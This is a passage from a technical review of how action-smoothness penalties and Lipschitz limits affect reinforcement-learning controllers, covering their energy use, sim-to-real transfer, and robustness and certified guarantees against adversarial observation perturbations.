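| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 ± 0.08 | 0.19 ± 0.002 | 25.92 ± 0.84 | 26.56 ± 0.26 |
| LCP | 3.21 ± 0.11 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 24.57 ± 1.17 | 26.03 ± 1.51 |

Compared with no smoothing, LCP reduced action jitter by 92%, energy use by 42% and task return by 10%. Ordinary smoothness rewards saved nearly as much energy, so LCP's main advantage is that it replaces several reward terms that each need tuning. The body's motion changed less than the actions did, with joint position jitter falling by 59%, because the robot's inertia had already filtered out much of the oscillation.

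### Wear as an inference

Mysore and colleagues conclude that CAPS significantly reduced the heating and wear of the drone's motors, but their results table reports only current. Lower current is good evidence of less heating, because resistive heating rises with the square of the current. It is weaker evidence of less wear, which also depends on vibration, temperature and the number of load reversals.

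Song and colleagues state in the original LipsNet paper that fluctuating actions wear out mechanical parts, and in a summary of its successor, LipsNet++, that less fluctuation increases a system's lifespan. The reasoning is plausible, but no standard formula converts a smoothness score into the life of a part such as a gearbox, because the same command causes different loads in different machines. Engineers can calculate the rated life of a ball bearing from its load. It is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so a 10% lower load gives about 37% more life.

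The Go2 trials come closer than most to measuring the quantities that determine wear, because they include joint torque and landing acceleration. A direct test would involve running identical robots with smooth and rough policies for many hours, then comparing gear play, the temperature of the motor windings and the time until parts failed. Such a test is slow and expensive, which may be why researchers rely on current, work and smoothness instead.

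### Transfer without other aids

Engineers usually prepare a policy for a real robot with domain randomization, which varies the simulator during training so that the real robot resembles one more variation. They may vary masses, friction and motor strength, or the colours and lighting of camera images. If they combine this with smoothness regularization, the policy's success on hardware doesn't show how much smoothness contributed.

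Chen and colleagues transferred their humanoid policies without further training to real robots, including the human-sized Fourier GR1 and Unitree H1 and the 0.85-metre Berkeley Humanoid. They report that the robots recovered from pushes and walked over irregular ground. But training combined LCP with domain randomization and an online adaptation method that infers the robot's dynamics from recent observations. These two additions could account for much of the robustness to pushes and terrain, while smoothing made the torques feasible for the motors.

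Song and colleagues also used LipsNet++ to drive a miniature vehicle. They report state-of-the-art noise robustness and smoothness across their simulated and real experiments. The vehicle test shows that the combined filter and controller can run on a real vehicle, but driving and legged locomotion place very different demands on a controller.

A test by Ahn and colleagues better isolates the effect of smoothing. They trained policies with PPO, CAPS and CATS to control a Franka Research 3 robot arm, without domain randomization or smoothness penalties in the reward. The policies received camera images, the target coordinates and the arm's joint readings. In the Reach task, the arm had to move its end to within 5 or 10 cm of a target and keep it there for one second. In Place Cube, the arm started out holding a cube and had to put it down within 5 cm of a target on the table.

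For each method and task, Ahn and colleagues deployed the policy with the highest 5 cm success rate in simulation. They tested each Reach policy on 36 real targets and each Place Cube policy on 10. The table shows the real-robot success rates converted to counts.

| Method | Reach within 5 cm, simulated | Reach within 5 cm, real | Reach within 10 cm, real | Place Cube, simulated | Place Cube, real |
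|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88.5% | 1 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 99.3% | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 99.9% | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 98.9% | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | 100% | 6 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 99.1% | 5 of 10 |

Smoothing clearly helped with Reach at 10 cm. The PPO policy oscillated on the real arm and could not stay near the target. Its smoothness score was 6.104, compared with 0.081 for CAPS and 0.105 for CATS. Neither domain randomization nor a different reward can explain the gap. Ahn and colleagues deployed only one policy per method, so luck in training may have contributed, particularly to the smaller difference between CAPS and CATS.

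Smoothing did not make the policies reliably meet the 5 cm standard on the real arm. CATS succeeded every time in simulation but only 6 times out of 36 on the real arm. CAPS had the smoothest commands but never met the standard. A smooth policy can still settle in the wrong place if the real camera images or the arm's response differ from the simulation. Correcting that error probably requires better calibration or more varied training.

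Place Cube gives no clear evidence that smoothing improves task success. Smoothing reduced the score by about 90%, from 0.977 to 0.094 with CAPS and 0.088 with CATS, but the success counts differ by only one or two trials. Ahn and colleagues point out that the arm only had to approach the target and release the cube, without holding its position afterwards. Jitter was therefore less likely to cause failure.

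To run PPO safely, the researchers scaled the position commands and used impedance control for all three methods. Impedance control makes the arm respond like a damped spring. Both measures soften abrupt commands, so the test may understate how badly the unsmoothed policy would behave without them.

### Smoothing and image adaptation on racing cars

A model racing car that steers by camera faces a larger gap between simulation and reality, because the real track has reflections, changing sunlight and camera shake. In *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing*, Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2022) trained SAC agents with and without CAPS smoothing. Some agents had no method for handling the visual gap, some had domain randomization of the images, and some used CycleGAN, a neural network that translates images between the simulated and real styles.

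Each agent attempted the real track 15 times at each of three speed settings. The slow setting allowed speeds from 1.125 to 8 metres per second, the middle one 1.125 to 9, and the fast one 3.15 to 9.3. Each cell shows the number of completed runs without CAPS, then with CAPS.

| Transfer method | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0 → 15 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
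| CycleGAN | 11 → 11 | 13 → 12 | 2 → 3 |

No agent completed a run, even with smoothing, unless the researchers also addressed the difference between simulated and real images. With domain randomization, agents with CAPS completed all 15 runs at the slow setting, while those without it completed none. With CycleGAN, agents completed 26 of 45 runs both with and without CAPS. Hsu and colleagues say that CAPS with CycleGAN improved the completion rate, but it did so only at the fast setting, by one run.

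CAPS made the CycleGAN cars faster. The average lap time fell from 22.20 to 17.36 seconds at the slow setting and from 17.20 to 14.71 at the fast one. The smoothness score fell by 78% for steering and 82% for speed. The lap times include only completed runs, so the averages at the fast setting come from two and three laps. Lap times also improved at the slow and middle settings, where the cars completed many more laps.

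The result for domain randomization is hard to attribute to smoothness, because this version of CAPS includes its own image randomization. Adding random noise to every pixel is a poor way to imitate a nearby view, so Hsu and colleagues created each neighbouring state by changing the image's brightness or contrast, rotating or blurring it, adding black and white specks, or covering part of it. The spatial term then penalized the agent for acting differently on the altered image. This smooths the policy but also directly trains it to ignore visual differences.

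When the researchers removed one kind of image alteration at a time, performance fell most without the specks or the blur. They suggest this is because real images contain more noise than simulated ones and blur when the car moves fast. This explanation concerns vision and has little to do with motors that can't follow rapid commands. The alterations weren't sufficient by themselves, and the agents with CAPS and no other transfer method never finished.

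*Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (Cao, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a later study by many of the same researchers, has a similar limitation. It used AWS DeepRacer, a platform for racing 1/18-scale cars. All the agents in its real-track comparison trained with random convolutions, a form of domain randomization that changes image textures but keeps the overall shapes. Agents trained without random convolutions never finished a real run.

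Their method, I-RAS, again combines the temporal penalty with a spatial penalty on altered images. They also tested an adaptive version that multiplies both penalties by

√(speed × reward)

with speed and reward each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At full speed and full reward, the penalties keep their full weight. At a tenth of full speed with full reward, they keep only 32% of it, which lets the car steer sharply through a bend.

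| Agent | Success in simulation, 100 runs | Success on the real track, 15 runs | Real lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 59% | 7 of 15 | 20.04 |
| I-RAS | 87% | 9 of 15 | 19.54 |
| I-RAS with adaptive weight | 95% | 11 of 15 | 19.36 |

The smoothed agents also did best on the real track, but a gap of four runs between the first row and the last could easily arise by chance. They were already well ahead in simulation. Plain SAC lost 12 percentage points between the simulated and real tests, while the two I-RAS agents lost 27 and 22. The smoothing penalties therefore seem to have improved the agents' driving rather than reduced their losses in transfer, although the two tests differed in difficulty, which complicates the comparison.

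The simulated ablations suggest that the better driving came from the altered images. The temporal penalty alone raised success from 59% to 65%, while the spatial penalty alone raised it to 84%. Changing the image's brightness, contrast, noise and blur had almost no effect, but rotating, shifting and scaling it brought success to 83%. Cao and colleagues suggest that these geometric changes imitate what the car might see a moment later. The steering score improved by only 16%, which seems too little to explain a rise of 28 percentage points in success.

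## What smoothness can guarantee against an adversary

Random noise rarely hits a policy's weakest point, but an adversary can aim for it. Many researchers expect smoothness to help against adversaries too. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a line of research that keeps policies consistent, or smooth, to make them robust to altered observations.

The argument that smooth actions lead to a robust return assumes that smooth actions come from an insensitive policy, that a policy insensitive to typical noise is also insensitive to the worst perturbation, and that small changes in action reduce return only slightly. None of these assumptions holds in general. The worked examples below each isolate one effect and do not describe trained policies.

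### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the threat as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, plus a set B(s) for every state s. This set contains the observations that the adversary may show the policy in place of s. Each step then runs as follows:

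1. The machine is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks a false observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy draws its action from π(·|ν(s)).
4. The machine moves on from s, the true state, and earns the reward for what it actually did.

In the continuous-control experiments, B(s) contains every observation in which each normalized reading is within ε of its true value. The budget ε was 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker. The adversary knows the policy and chooses an observation based only on the current state.

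For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the "action" is the false observation and the reward has its sign reversed. The value of a state under this adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γṼ(s′)], with the action drawn from π(·|ŝ)

Applying this equation repeatedly converges to the exact answer when the problem is small enough to list every state.

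Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with three states and two actions, where the adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and action 1 earns 1 in the other two. With γ = 0.99, the policy that is best without an adversary earns a return of 100. But if the adversary shows the second state whenever the agent is in the first, and the first state otherwise, that policy always chooses the wrong action and its return falls to zero. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability earns 50 with or without the adversary.

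The coin-tossing policy behaves identically in every state, so it is as smooth as a policy can be. The adversary does not reduce its return, but even without an adversary the policy earns only half the available return.

No policy in this example is best in every state. Always taking action 1 earns 100 from the second and third states but nothing from the first. To earn anything from the first state under attack, a policy must sometimes take action 2 there. The adversary can then show the first state in place of the other two and trigger action 2 where it is wrong, so the policy earns less than 100 from them.

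### A penalty on the worst observation

Zhang and colleagues therefore settle for a policy whose action distribution changes little within B(s). For PPO, whose actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance C, they add this penalty to the loss:

½ Σ max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The maximum runs over ŝ in B(s) and the sum over the states in the collected data. For DDPG, whose policy is deterministic, the penalty is proportional to

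Σ max ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖

This regularizer is almost the same as SR²L, which also penalizes the worst neighbour. If a policy has one action and Jacobian J = (0.1, 5), an adversary who can shift both readings at once, each by up to 0.1, can change the action by 0.1 × (0.1 + 5) = 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues approximate the maximum with either Langevin dynamics or convex relaxation. With convex relaxation, the penalty is an upper bound on the true maximum, so reducing it lowers a guaranteed limit on how much the action can change at the states in the data. This limit does not directly bound the return.

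### A smooth path can hide a steep slope

Suppose that one of the readings, y, measures sideways lean, and that nothing ever pushes the machine sideways. On every path the machine takes, y stays at zero. Let the policy be

a = 50y

Every recorded action is then zero, so the temporal penalty is zero and the smoothness score is perfect. But an adversary that shifts the reading by 0.1 moves the action by 5, and one that alternates the sign of the shift switches the action between +5 and −5 at every step.

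Ahn and colleagues' theorem for CATS gives no protection here, because it only compares states where y is zero. L2C2 and ASAP also miss the slope, because y is zero in all the neighbours they use. A penalty on the Jacobian, a search for the worst neighbour and the spatial term in CAPS would each detect it.

Such a slope would come from the initial weights and the rest of training, and a temporal penalty would only leave it in place. A slope of 50 would be unusual. The low sensitivity to noise that Ahn and colleagues measured suggests that CATS policies are seldom this fragile in directions that vary during normal operation. However, their test of return under noise scaled each error to the natural variation of the reading. A reading that never varied would have received no noise, so the test could not have revealed this weakness.

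A robust policy need not be smooth either. A policy that ignores its sensors and alternates between +1 and −1 on an internal clock is as rough as a policy can be, but false observations cannot change its actions.

### Typical noise and chosen perturbations

A spatial penalty looks beyond the visited path, but penalties differ in whether they measure an average effect or the worst one. If each of n readings has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square change of action is about

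σ‖J‖_F

where the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. CAPS's Gaussian neighbours and penalties on the squared Jacobian entries therefore control this norm. An adversary that may choose any perturbation of length ℓ can change the action by about ‖J‖ℓ, where the operator norm ‖J‖ is the slope in the steepest direction. Worst-case penalties control that norm.

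For example, a policy with 100 inputs might have a slope of 5 in one direction and be flat in all the others, so both norms equal 5. Noise with σ = 0.01 on each input changes the action by a root-mean-square 0.05. The noise vector has a typical length of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, but hardly any of that length lies along the steep direction. An adversary can align a perturbation of the same length with the steep direction and change the action by 0.5, ten times as much.

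In general, the ratio is √n × ‖J‖/‖J‖_F, which can't exceed √n and shrinks as the slope spreads over more directions. For Hopper, with 11 readings and 3 action components, the ratio is between 1.9 and 3.3. The gap is therefore modest for a small robot but becomes serious for a controller with hundreds of inputs.

A penalty on the Frobenius norm is still useful against an adversary, because the operator norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm. Making the Frobenius norm small enough therefore limits the policy's sensitivity in every direction, at least at the visited states. Choosing the penalty weight by testing the policy under random noise is risky, because a slope that hardly matters under noise may matter a great deal under attack.

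Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant K avoid this problem, because K limits the slope in all directions and on all inputs. But if K refers to Euclidean distance and the adversary may shift each of n readings by up to ε, the observation can move by up to ε√n, so a K that seems small may guarantee little. With Walker's 17 readings, ε = 0.05 and K = 4, the bound on the change in action is 0.82, or 41% of a range from −1 to 1.

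Averaging over states also hides weaknesses. A policy with a slope of 50 in one visited state out of a hundred and a slope of zero in the rest has an average slope of only 0.5. If the steep states occur when a foot lands, the adversary needs to attack only at those moments. The regularizer of Zhang and colleagues takes the maximum over perturbations but sums the results over states, so it has the same problem.

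### Small changes of action can cause large losses

Even a policy with a small slope everywhere can lose a lot of return under attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes a neural network's erratic response to small input changes from an intrinsic weakness of the policy. Its example of intrinsic weakness is a grid-world agent that learned the optimal policy without a neural network. An adversary can still mislead this agent by misreporting its position. Regularizing a network addresses the erratic response but does not explicitly address the policy's intrinsic weakness.

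A one-dimensional system makes the point for continuous control. Suppose the distance x from a target grows by 20% per step if the controller does nothing:

x′ = 1.2x + a

The controller observes x + δ, where the adversary chooses δ between −ε and ε, and responds with a = −k(x + δ). Substituting gives

x′ = (1.2 − k)x − kδ

The gain k is the slope of the policy, so its action changes by at most kε at any one step. But the state carries the effect of each error forward, multiplied by 1.2 − k at every step. Adding up these effects, the adversary can drive the state to a distance of

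kε / (1 − |1.2 − k|)

as long as k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The table compares four gains under an error that stays constant and one that changes sign at every step.

| Gain k | Immediate change of action | Distance under a constant error | Distance under an alternating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3ε | 3ε | 0.16ε |
| 0.6 | 0.6ε | 1.5ε | 0.38ε |
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε | 1.2ε |
| 2.0 | 2ε | 1.1ε | 10ε |

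A flatter policy can be less safe. Lowering the gain from 1.2 to 0.3 cuts the immediate change in action to a quarter, but it lets the adversary push the machine 2.5 times as far. Any policy with a gain below 0.2, including the perfectly smooth policy a = 0, lets the machine run away from the target even without an adversary.

The attack on the policy with k = 0.3 is a constant error, which causes no jitter. Starting from the target, the machine moves steadily away, covering about two thirds of the final distance in ten steps, and the action settles at a constant value of size 0.6ε. An engineer watching the smoothness score would see nothing wrong. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding of perturbations along trajectories, which does not occur in supervised learning, as a recurring theme of the field.

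Smoothing helps a policy that starts too steep. Lowering the gain from 2 to 1.2 reduces the worst distance from 10ε to 1.2ε. Since unregularized policies often respond too sharply, as in the tracking problem, moderate smoothing may well improve robustness in practice. Smoothing becomes a problem when the penalty pushes the gain below what the task needs, and the penalty contains no information about what gain that is.

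Memory can help where a lower slope can't. In the example, let the constant error be b, so the controller reads y = x + b. A controller that knows the dynamics can compare what it expected with what it read:

1.2y + a − y′ = 0.2b

Two readings therefore reveal the error, and the controller can subtract it. Sensor noise or an inexact model would hide a small b, and an adversary could vary its error to stay consistent with the dynamics, but only until the error reached the budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest future work on policies that depend on past observations. The grid-world study also includes a robust policy from a solver for partially observed problems, where an agent has to infer the true state.

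### How much return the bound protects

Zhang and colleagues connect smoothness to return with a theorem that holds for any task with bounded rewards. The theorem uses the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

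Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the constant and corrected it. The loss of return under the worst adversary is at most

2 max|R| / (1 − γ)² × E[TV]

Here max|R| is the largest reward in absolute value, and TV is the distance between the policy's action distributions for the true state and for the adversary's observation. The average is over the states the policy visits without an attack. Zhang and colleagues had used the largest distance over all states, which gives a looser bound and does not match the average in their regularizer.

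The original constant was 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|. The proof adds two terms, and the first lacked a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Including it gives [2/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R| = 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000 times max|R|, so the correction makes no practical difference.

With γ = 0.99, discounting gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The square arises because the adversary has 100 chances to cause a wrong action, and each wrong action can reduce the reward for up to 100 steps.

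The return always lies between −100 max|R| and 100 max|R|, so no policy can lose more than 200 max|R|. The bound is informative only if it is below 200 max|R|, which requires an expected total variation below 0.01.

For normal distributions with standard deviation σ, a small shift d in the mean action gives a total variation of about 0.4d/σ. Keeping total variation to 0.01 therefore allows a shift of only 0.025σ, or 0.005 when σ = 0.2. A policy with a slope of 5 shifts its mean action by that much when the observation changes by 0.001, which is 1/75 of the Hopper budget. None of the smoothness scores reported for ordinary methods comes with evidence that the policy is flat enough in the worst direction to stay within this limit across the whole budget.

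The bound is nearly tight for some tasks, so more careful arithmetic alone could not improve it much. Consider a machine that earns 1 per step until it takes a fatal action, and −1 per step from then on. If the adversary raises the probability of the fatal action from 0 to 0.001 per step, the machine loses 18.2 of its return of 100, and the bound on this loss is 20. If the wrong action instead affects only the reward of a single step, the loss is 0.2 and the bound is a hundred times too large. A tighter guarantee would need to use facts about the task, such as how quickly the machine recovers from a mistake.

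Andam and colleagues derive another bound that does use such a fact. Its first term uses the advantage A(s, a), which compares the return from one action with the policy's average, to measure how much worse the actions under attack are than the policy's usual ones. This distinguishes harmful changes of action from harmless ones. But the bound has a second term, 2γ max|A|/(1 − γ)² times the expected total variation, which can be just as large as before.

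#### Deterministic policies

Most robots run on the mean action without added randomness, and for such a policy the bound is useless. The policy puts all its probability on one action, so any change to that action, however small, gives a total variation of 1. If the adversary can change the action in every visited state, the bound is 20,000 max|R|, which is a hundred times the largest possible loss.

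Zhang and colleagues call the distance "malformed" in this case and add normally distributed noise to each action, so the guarantee applies to the noisy policy. To keep the total variation below 0.01 when the adversary can shift the action by 0.1, the noise needs a standard deviation of 4. That is twice the width of an action range from −1 to 1, and no controller could work with that much noise. Even moderate noise makes smooth commands jittery, so strengthening the guarantee makes the actions less smooth.

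In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) make the dependence on noise explicit. They use the older constant and replace the total variation with cLε, where L is an upper bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant, computed from the weights. For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every component, c is 1/(σ√(2π)), so it grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. They acknowledge that the result can be loose.

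They also prove that setting weights to zero never raises this bound, and conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust. That doesn't follow, because the slope can rise even when its upper bound falls. Suppose two hidden units both pass on the reading y, and the output is 5 times the first minus 5 times the second. The two cancel, so the policy's slope is 0. Deleting the second output weight raises the slope to 5, while the bound L falls from 10 to 7.1.

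### Certifying return by adding noise at run time

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return itself. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh normal noise δ with standard deviation σ to every observation o, both in training and when the controller runs, so the policy acts on o + δ. It does not constrain the policy's slope. The noise masks small differences between observations, which makes the adversary's perturbation hard to distinguish from the noise.

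The adversary in this setting has one budget B for the whole episode:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where ε_t is its perturbation at step t. It can react to everything that has happened so far and spend its budget at the steps that matter most. If the smoothed policy reaches a certain return with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it still reaches that return with probability at least

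Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 78% when B is half of σ, 61% when B equals σ and 24% when B is twice σ.

The proof shows that, in the worst possible task, an adversary can do no better than to use its entire budget on one reading at the first step. The problem then reduces to distinguishing two normal distributions whose means differ by B, which gives the formula. Kumar and colleagues construct a task and a policy for which the guarantee is exact, so nobody can improve it without assuming more about the task.

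To certify an average return, they run the smoothed policy for 10,000 episodes without an adversary and record how often the return exceeds each possible threshold. They then lower each frequency according to the formula, with an allowance for sampling error, and add up the results.

Policy smoothing can guarantee a level of return even when an attack changes individual actions. In Pong, for example, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is travelling away from the paddle. Zhang and colleagues instead guaranteed the Pong score by proving that no attack within the budget would change any action in the recorded games. The same argument yields no guarantee on return when actions are continuous, because almost any perturbation changes them a little.

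The certificates were strong enough to be useful on short tasks. On Cartpole and a single round of Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average score was higher than what undefended agents scored under a practical attack. Kumar and colleagues also certified a continuous controller on Mountain Car, where the agent observes two quantities and has to drive a car up a hill.

Kumar and colleagues report that the certificates do not scale with the length of the game. This is because the adversary's total budget grows with the number of steps. An adversary that may shift each of Hopper's 11 readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps uses a total of 0.075 × √11,000 = 7.9. With σ = 0.2, this is 39 times the noise level, and the guaranteed probability is practically zero. Raising σ to 7.9 would reduce this ratio to one, but the noise would then be about eight times as large as the normal variation of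 the readings.

Later work has tried to improve on the same idea. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on average return directly by optimization, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) aims to certify larger budgets. Both define the smoothed policy for discrete actions and still add random noise to every observation.

That noise can make a motor controller's commands much rougher, a problem that does not appear in discrete games. If a policy has a slope of 5 and the observation noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the action, drawn afresh at every step. A flatter policy would pass on less of the noise, so the penalties that reduce jitter could make policy smoothing more practical on hardware, although the certificate depends only on p, B and σ.

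## Tests of smooth policies under adversarial observations

General bounds on return are too loose to rank real controllers, so researchers attack trained policies and measure how much return remains. The result also depends on the attack, so a weak one can make a fragile policy look robust.

### Noise, gradients and trained adversaries

Random noise is the mildest common test. A gradient-based attack, called maximal action difference (MAD) in continuous control, uses the policy's derivatives to find, at each step, the allowed observation that changes the action most. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes the same kind of steps as the SR²L search for the worst neighbouring state.

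Other attacks are designed to reduce the return itself. Robust SARSA trains a critic for the policy under attack and picks observations that lead to actions with low value by the critic's estimates. SA-RL and PA-AD use reinforcement learning to train a second policy that generates the false observations, and reward it for lowering the first policy's return.

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran all of these attacks on policies trained without a defence. The table shows the policies' mean returns.

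| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2923 | 1763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker | 4662 | 4628 | 4507 | 1062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 4463 | 918 | 1049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5381 | 5329 | 1768 | 1097 | −1398 | −3107 |

The Walker policy loses 93% of its return under PA-AD, compared with about 1% under random noise and 3% under MAD. Either of the two weaker tests alone would make the policy look very robust.

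MAD can miss serious weaknesses because it measures only how much the action changes, not how that change affects the machine. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a gain of 0.3, errors of +ε and −ε change the action equally, so they score the same under MAD. Alternating between them moves the machine only 0.16ε from its target, while holding either one constant moves it 3ε. A trained adversary can learn to hold the error constant because its reward covers the whole episode.

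No single trained adversary is always the strongest. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and less on Walker and Ant. A policy may withstand one of them because that adversary was poorly trained.

### Smoothness penalties under gradient attacks

Shen and colleagues included an early test of this kind in their 2020 paper on SR²L. They disturbed the observations of trained policies on Swimmer and HalfCheetah with either uniform random errors or errors found by ten steps of gradient search. Each policy ran for ten episodes per setting. Both kinds of error lowered the reward as ε grew, but the reward fell more slowly for TRPO-SR than for plain TRPO and varied much less at large ε. Both regularized versions of DDPG showed similar improvements.

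The attack maximized the same difference between actions that the SR²L penalty minimizes. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that smoothing the policy reduces the damage from attacks designed to change its actions. An attack designed to lower the return might have exposed weaknesses that the penalty does not address. DDPG-SR-C is a partial exception, because its penalty acts on the critic while the attack targeted the actor.

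The gradient search may also have been weaker against the smoother policies if its steps shrank with the gradient, as they do in the training pseudocode. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the policies are deterministic. If a policy has a slope of 5, each step would double the part of the error that changes the action, and the error would soon reach the budget, but with a slope of 1, ten steps would increase that part by only about 50% in total. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) avoids this problem in its attacks on classic control tasks by using only the sign of the gradient, so the step size does not depend on the policy's slope.

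A later test of the SR²L penalty has similar limits. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated team of three flying agents to collect data from four ground sensors. They used a second network, rather than gradient steps, to find the worst neighbouring state. They trained five models and tested each 100 times. The table gives the mission completion time and its variation.

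| Disturbance | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.08 ± 0.85 | 18.15 ± 0.75 |
| Random, ε = 0.05 | 18.68 ± 1.97 | 18.33 ± 2.23 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.025 | 19.33 ± 1.76 | 18.51 ± 0.65 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 19.76 ± 2.85 | 18.84 ± 1.12 |

At the larger budget, the attack delayed the unpenalized team by 1.68 and the penalized team by 0.69. Without an attack, the penalty barely reduced performance, but these differences are small compared with the variation. The attacking network also had the same objective as the penalty. In this simulation, the agents move exactly as commanded and cannot fall over, so a wrong action does little more than send them on a detour.

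### Attacks on networks with a Lipschitz limit

The pendulum experiment in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* is a harder test because the attack minimized the return. The simulator was differentiable, so the researchers could calculate how an error in each observation would affect later rewards. They used gradient descent to optimize these errors over windows of 50 time steps.

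The unconstrained policy could not hold the pendulum upright under observation errors of up to 0.11. A Sandwich network with a limit of γ = 4 held it up with only minor oscillations. Under that limit, an error of 0.11 can change the network's output by at most 0.44. A much smaller error can reverse the motor near one of the unconstrained policy's sharp switching boundaries.

The researchers trained ten policies for each limit and tested them from 1,024 starting states. Robustness increased steadily as the limit became tighter, until γ = 3, where the policies performed worse even without an attack. At γ = 4, the gain in robustness reduced the return without an attack by less than 3%. This is the clearest evidence that limiting a policy's slope can protect the return in continuous control, but it comes from one simple machine.

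The researchers could not compute gradients through the Pong simulator, so their attack maximized the change in the network's output instead. The table gives the policy's score without an attack, where 21 is a perfect win, and the smallest disturbance that made it lose. The Euclidean attack limits the total size of the change to the image, and the per-pixel attack limits the change to each pixel. Disturbance sizes are comparable only within a column.

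| Network | Clean score | Random noise | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Sandwich, γ = 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich, γ = 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, γ = 20 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich, γ = 60 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 58.1 | 0.94 |
| Sandwich, γ = 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |
| Cayley, γ = 100 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
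| Spectral normalization, γ = 60 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalization, γ = 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |

The Sandwich network with γ = 10 withstood Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large as the unconstrained network did, and its clean score was only 0.6 points lower. Tightening the limit to γ = 5 lowered the clean score and the robustness. The researchers suggest that the γ = 5 networks may not have finished training.

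Robustness to random noise was a poor predictor of robustness to attacks. The Cayley network with γ = 100 was slightly less robust to random noise than the unconstrained network, but an attack had to be 2.8 times as large to defeat it.

The slope did not reliably predict robustness either. With γ = 100, the spectrally normalized and Sandwich networks had almost the same steepest slope (42.4 and 42.5), but the Sandwich network withstood attacks twice as large. It also played better without an attack, so an attack had to do more damage to make it lose. With γ = 60, the spectrally normalized network was about one-thirtieth as steep as the unconstrained one but lost to an attack half as large. It was barely winning even without an attack, so it had little return to lose.

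### Worst-case penalties against trained adversaries

The largest evaluation tests penalties designed to defend against adversaries. Andam and colleagues attacked each method on each task with 2,328 adversaries (1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA) trained with different settings. Earlier evaluations used 30 to 216. Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes, and the full set took about 1,382 CPU-hours per method and task.

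SA is Zhang and colleagues' SR²L-like penalty on the worst observation. Andam and colleagues also tested two other methods with and without this penalty. Radial trains the policy on its PPO loss under worst-case observations, and WocaR-RL favours actions with the best worst-case value. Each cell shows the return without an attack, then the lowest return among the three attack families.

| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 |
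|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4903 → 3796 | 3555 → 1129 | 6129 → 401 |
| SA with adaptive weight | 4983 → 4802 | 2276 → 1074 | 5763 → 3866 |
| WocaR-RL | 5666 → −89 | 3317 → 596 | 6403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4786 → 4397 | 3147 → 1151 | 4800 → 4444 |
| Radial | 4054 → 4028 | 3487 → 859 | 3114 → 543 |
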